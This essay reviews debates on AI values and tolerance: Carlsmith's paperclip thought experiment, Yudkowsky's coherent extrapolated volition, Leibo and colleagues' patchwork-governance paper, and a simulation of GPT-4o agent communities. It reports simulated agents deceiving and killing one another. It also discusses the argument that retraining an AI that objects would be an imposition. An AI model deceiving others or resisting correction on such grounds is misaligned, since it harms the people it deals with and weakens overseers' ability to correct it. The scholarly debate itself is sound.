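Carlsmith separates having different values from being a threat by imagining a group of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law and treat their neighbours kindly, but spend their spare money on paperclips, which they keep in their garages. In a liberal society this is their own business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. He then supposes that they work harder and cooperate better than other people, and that everyone gets richer from trading with them. Within a few decades they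 will hold more power than all other groups combined, without cheating or hurting anyone. Everyone else will still have a large, secure place to live as they like, but most of the galaxies within reach will become paperclips.

Carlsmith thinks it would be a catastrophic waste for peaceful paperclip makers to take territory that belongs to nobody. But he distinguishes this from an AI killing people and taking what they own, which would justify fighting back in self-defence. Others may compete with the paperclip makers for unowned territory, but don't have the same justification for using force. If any difference in values could justify violence, he argues, people would have to choose between constant violence and everyone having the same values.

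Carlsmith also points out that if Yudkowsky had replaced the Babyeaters in *Three Worlds Collide* with a species that merely wasted its planets on paperclips, readers would have felt much less pressure to intervene. The aliens in the Fridman interview create similar pressure because their society contains something like factory farming. Carlsmith agrees that preventing torture or genocide can justify crossing a border, but in such cases someone inside the border is already violating another's boundaries. If Fridman woke up among peaceful aliens who made paperclips and did not suffer, Carlsmith thinks he should mostly leave them alone. So a reader who wants to rescue the Babyeater children may have no general wish to make aliens live as humans do.

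One objection is that AIs may not be conscious, so there may be nobody to tolerate. Carlsmith is unsure, but leans towards respecting sophisticated agents anyway. He doubts that present ideas of consciousness are clear enough for so much to depend on them, and notes that aliens might deny humans respect because human minds lacked some feature the aliens thought essential. Cooperation also brings practical benefits whether or not the other party is conscious.

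Carlsmith accepts that tolerance alone doesn't guarantee a good future. People could obey every law while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared, perhaps because the beings who had them lost out to more efficient competitors. Those who care about these things also need enough power to preserve them. And if AIs gain nearly all the power, human niceness won't protect anyone. But he thinks there may be important stages before then when humans and AIs are evenly enough matched for both to gain from respecting each other.

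### Choosing the values of those who come next

Humans differ from most civilisations in the earlier examples because they are making their neighbours, the AIs, and can try to choose their values. Carlsmith discusses Hanson's objection that people wouldn't think of controlling their own descendants this much. Human values have changed enormously, and Hanson thinks this was mostly because of competition and technological change rather than better reasoning. He expects distant descendants to have values very unlike present ones even without AI. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make everyone after them more Greek.

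Carlsmith replies that nearly anyone, including beings who wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that their ancestors hadn't arranged for someone else to exist instead. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would approve if they understood what had happened. If Aristotle could have been persuaded that slavery was wrong, he would have defeated his own deeper aims by preventing its abolition. But if the Greeks would still have been horrified after full reflection, their example is a poor reason to be relaxed about the future.

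He also denies that choosing future values amounts to brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. Someone who diverts it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, hasn't altered Sally, because she never existed. By this reasoning, giving a new AI human values isn't imposition, but retraining an existing AI that has its own values and objects to the change would be, if the AI counts as an agent at all.

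Once such AIs exist, people will have to decide how much say to give them. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, meaning what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, to the extent that those wishes agreed. He wanted to count everyone's wishes, not only the programmers', partly out of fairness. Carlsmith asks why this fairness should stop at humans. If the reason for leaving AIs out is that their values would make the future worse by human standards, the programmers could use the same reason to leave out most humans.

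He would plausibly include intelligent AIs that count morally, though he wouldn't let them, or anyone else, torture people or keep slaves. In 2008, Yudkowsky advised against creating such AIs until people were much better prepared. Carlsmith agrees, but worries that people will need another plan.

### A patchwork of local norms

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues object to the search for one set of values to give to AI. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they say they don't speak for the company. They argue that much AI safety research, including coherent extrapolated volition, relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing. They prefer to assume that deep disagreement will last,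 and ask how people can live together anyway.

They answer that societies depend less on shared values than on institutions and habits for handling conflict. A losing party may accept a judge's ruling because it thinks the procedure was fair, because the state would enforce the ruling anyway, or because it benefits from the system as a whole. The paper's title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt out of many different pieces.

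For AI, they recommend four principles:

1. **Contextual grounding.** A system should know enough about its situation to judge what is appropriate there. A mildly offensive joke might suit an assistant for comedy writers but not one that handles technical support.
2. **Community customisation.** Different communities should shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society.
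3. **Continual adaptation.** A system should go on learning from people's approval and disapproval as norms change.
4. **Polycentric governance.** Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority, so that no single body decides everything.

The patchwork society that Leibo and colleagues compare to a quilt still involves some imposition. They accept that communities make demands on outsiders, as when environmental groups lobby for laws that bind everyone. One of their examples of how institutions hold a society together is the federal government's use of its power to desegregate schools in the American South. That imposition protected people whom segregation hurt. So even a patchwork society needs some way to decide which practices it won't tolerate.

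A reader raised this difficulty in the comments on the LessWrong version. The reader wrote that some things are simply atrocities, and that one should oppose a community that considers them essential to its culture, not compromise with it. The paper does say that a patchwork society can condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, as a practical principle that protects coexistence. Like Popper's argument for suppressing the intolerant, this principle would justify stopping a war between communities more easily than stopping cruelty inside one.

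Other readers denied that researchers assume convergence. One said that people's values can differ without anyone being irrational, and that Yudkowsky's proposal acts only where human values already agree. A defender of the paper replied that someone has to judge where they agree, and will do so from inside a particular culture. People learn important moral rules and arbitrary local ones in the same way, and the two feel much the same. If that person claims to have found values everyone shares, people from another culture may see the claim as an imposition. This is a persuasive warning against overconfidence, but it doesn't show that no values are widely shared.

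Leibo and colleagues theorise that values come largely from social experience, so institutions can change what people want. One reader objected that biology limits how much they can. Hunters may see that the animals they kill follow norms among themselves, but they don't adopt those norms. An AI might likewise understand human customs perfectly and remain indifferent to them.

The most pressing criticism came from a reader who expected AI to escape human control within a few years and thought that teaching chatbots manners missed the point. Leibo and colleagues replied that inappropriate behaviour will do more harm as people give AIs more authority, and that lessons from governing chatbots will carry over to more powerful systems. They also say the main danger is any person, AI or alliance gaining overwhelming power. They want decentralised methods of correcting AIs, designed so that attempts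 to manipulate the methods make them stronger. Such methods would be valuable, but Leibo and colleagues don't yet explain how to build them. Like Hanson's law, their arrangement works only while no member can ignore the others.

### Communities of language-model agents

Researchers can now give AI agents different values and watch how they treat each other. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 25 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, into a simulated community with three factories. Each agent needed about one unit of resources a day to stay alive and began with enough for about a week. The factories were more productive with more workers, who had to share what they made. Total output could approach but never reach 25 units a day, so the factories could not support all 25 agents indefinitely.

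Every day, the agents observed their surroundings, exchanged messages and chose what to do. They could work, explore, spend resources to create a new agent, give resources away, try to merge two factories or attack. An attack was more likely to succeed if the attacker had more resources than the target. The chance was 50 per cent if they had equal resources and about 88 per cent if the attacker had two units more. A successful attacker killed the target and took everything it had. A failed attack had no effect, so attacking was unusually safe.

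The researchers used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. They wrote one instruction to strengthen each value and another to suppress it. For benevolence, they instructed agents either to care for those close to them or to ignore others' needs. The main measure was the average population over the run, divided by the starting population.

| Change to all agents' values | What happened to the community |
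|---|---|
| Less benevolence or less concern for security | The population quickly collapsed |
| More desire for power or for excitement | The population stayed low |
| Less respect for tradition | The population briefly boomed, then levelled off |
| More or less conformity | Little difference |

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how many members a thriving community could lose before it tended to collapse. The usual number was 19. It fell to about 5 without benevolence and to about 11 when agents rejected power, and it rose to about 21 without tradition. A strong desire for power was harmful too, and agents who valued power betrayed and deceived each other more. In one run, an agent without benevolence sent a weaker one misleading messages to lower its guard before attacking.

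When the researchers gave an instruction to only a quarter, half or three-quarters of the agents, the results could change suddenly as the share rose. The main text puts the turning point for suppressed benevolence at around 25 per cent, but an appendix describes abrupt changes for benevolence at around 50 per cent. The exact figure is very uncertain because there were only three runs at each level. Tests with a second model, from the company Mistral, gave similar overall patterns.

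Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the environment harsh, which made cooperation more important for survival. They say the results may not apply where resources are plentiful or institutions are strong. They also used another language model, GPT-5, to identify betrayal and deception, and GPT-5 may share some of the agents' biases.

The experiment tests whether agents cooperate or prey on each other, but not whether they impose their values. An agent can kill another for its resources, but has no action that changes what another agent values. Persuasion could hardly have a lasting effect, because the program repeats each agent's original instruction every time that agent has to respond. The agents also have no customs that others could object to. In the mixed communities, agents with a special instruction live among agents with none, so two groups with opposing values never meet.

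A test of whether agents impose their values could keep most of this design. The researchers might tell half the agents to rest every seventh day and the other half to work every day, and let any agent spend resources to rewrite another's instruction. They could make food plentiful so that no agent needed to interfere to survive. They could then raise the amount of resources needed for a rewrite, to measure how much agents would give up to change a practice that did them no harm. They could also test whether agents would stop once the other group could rewrite their instructions in return.
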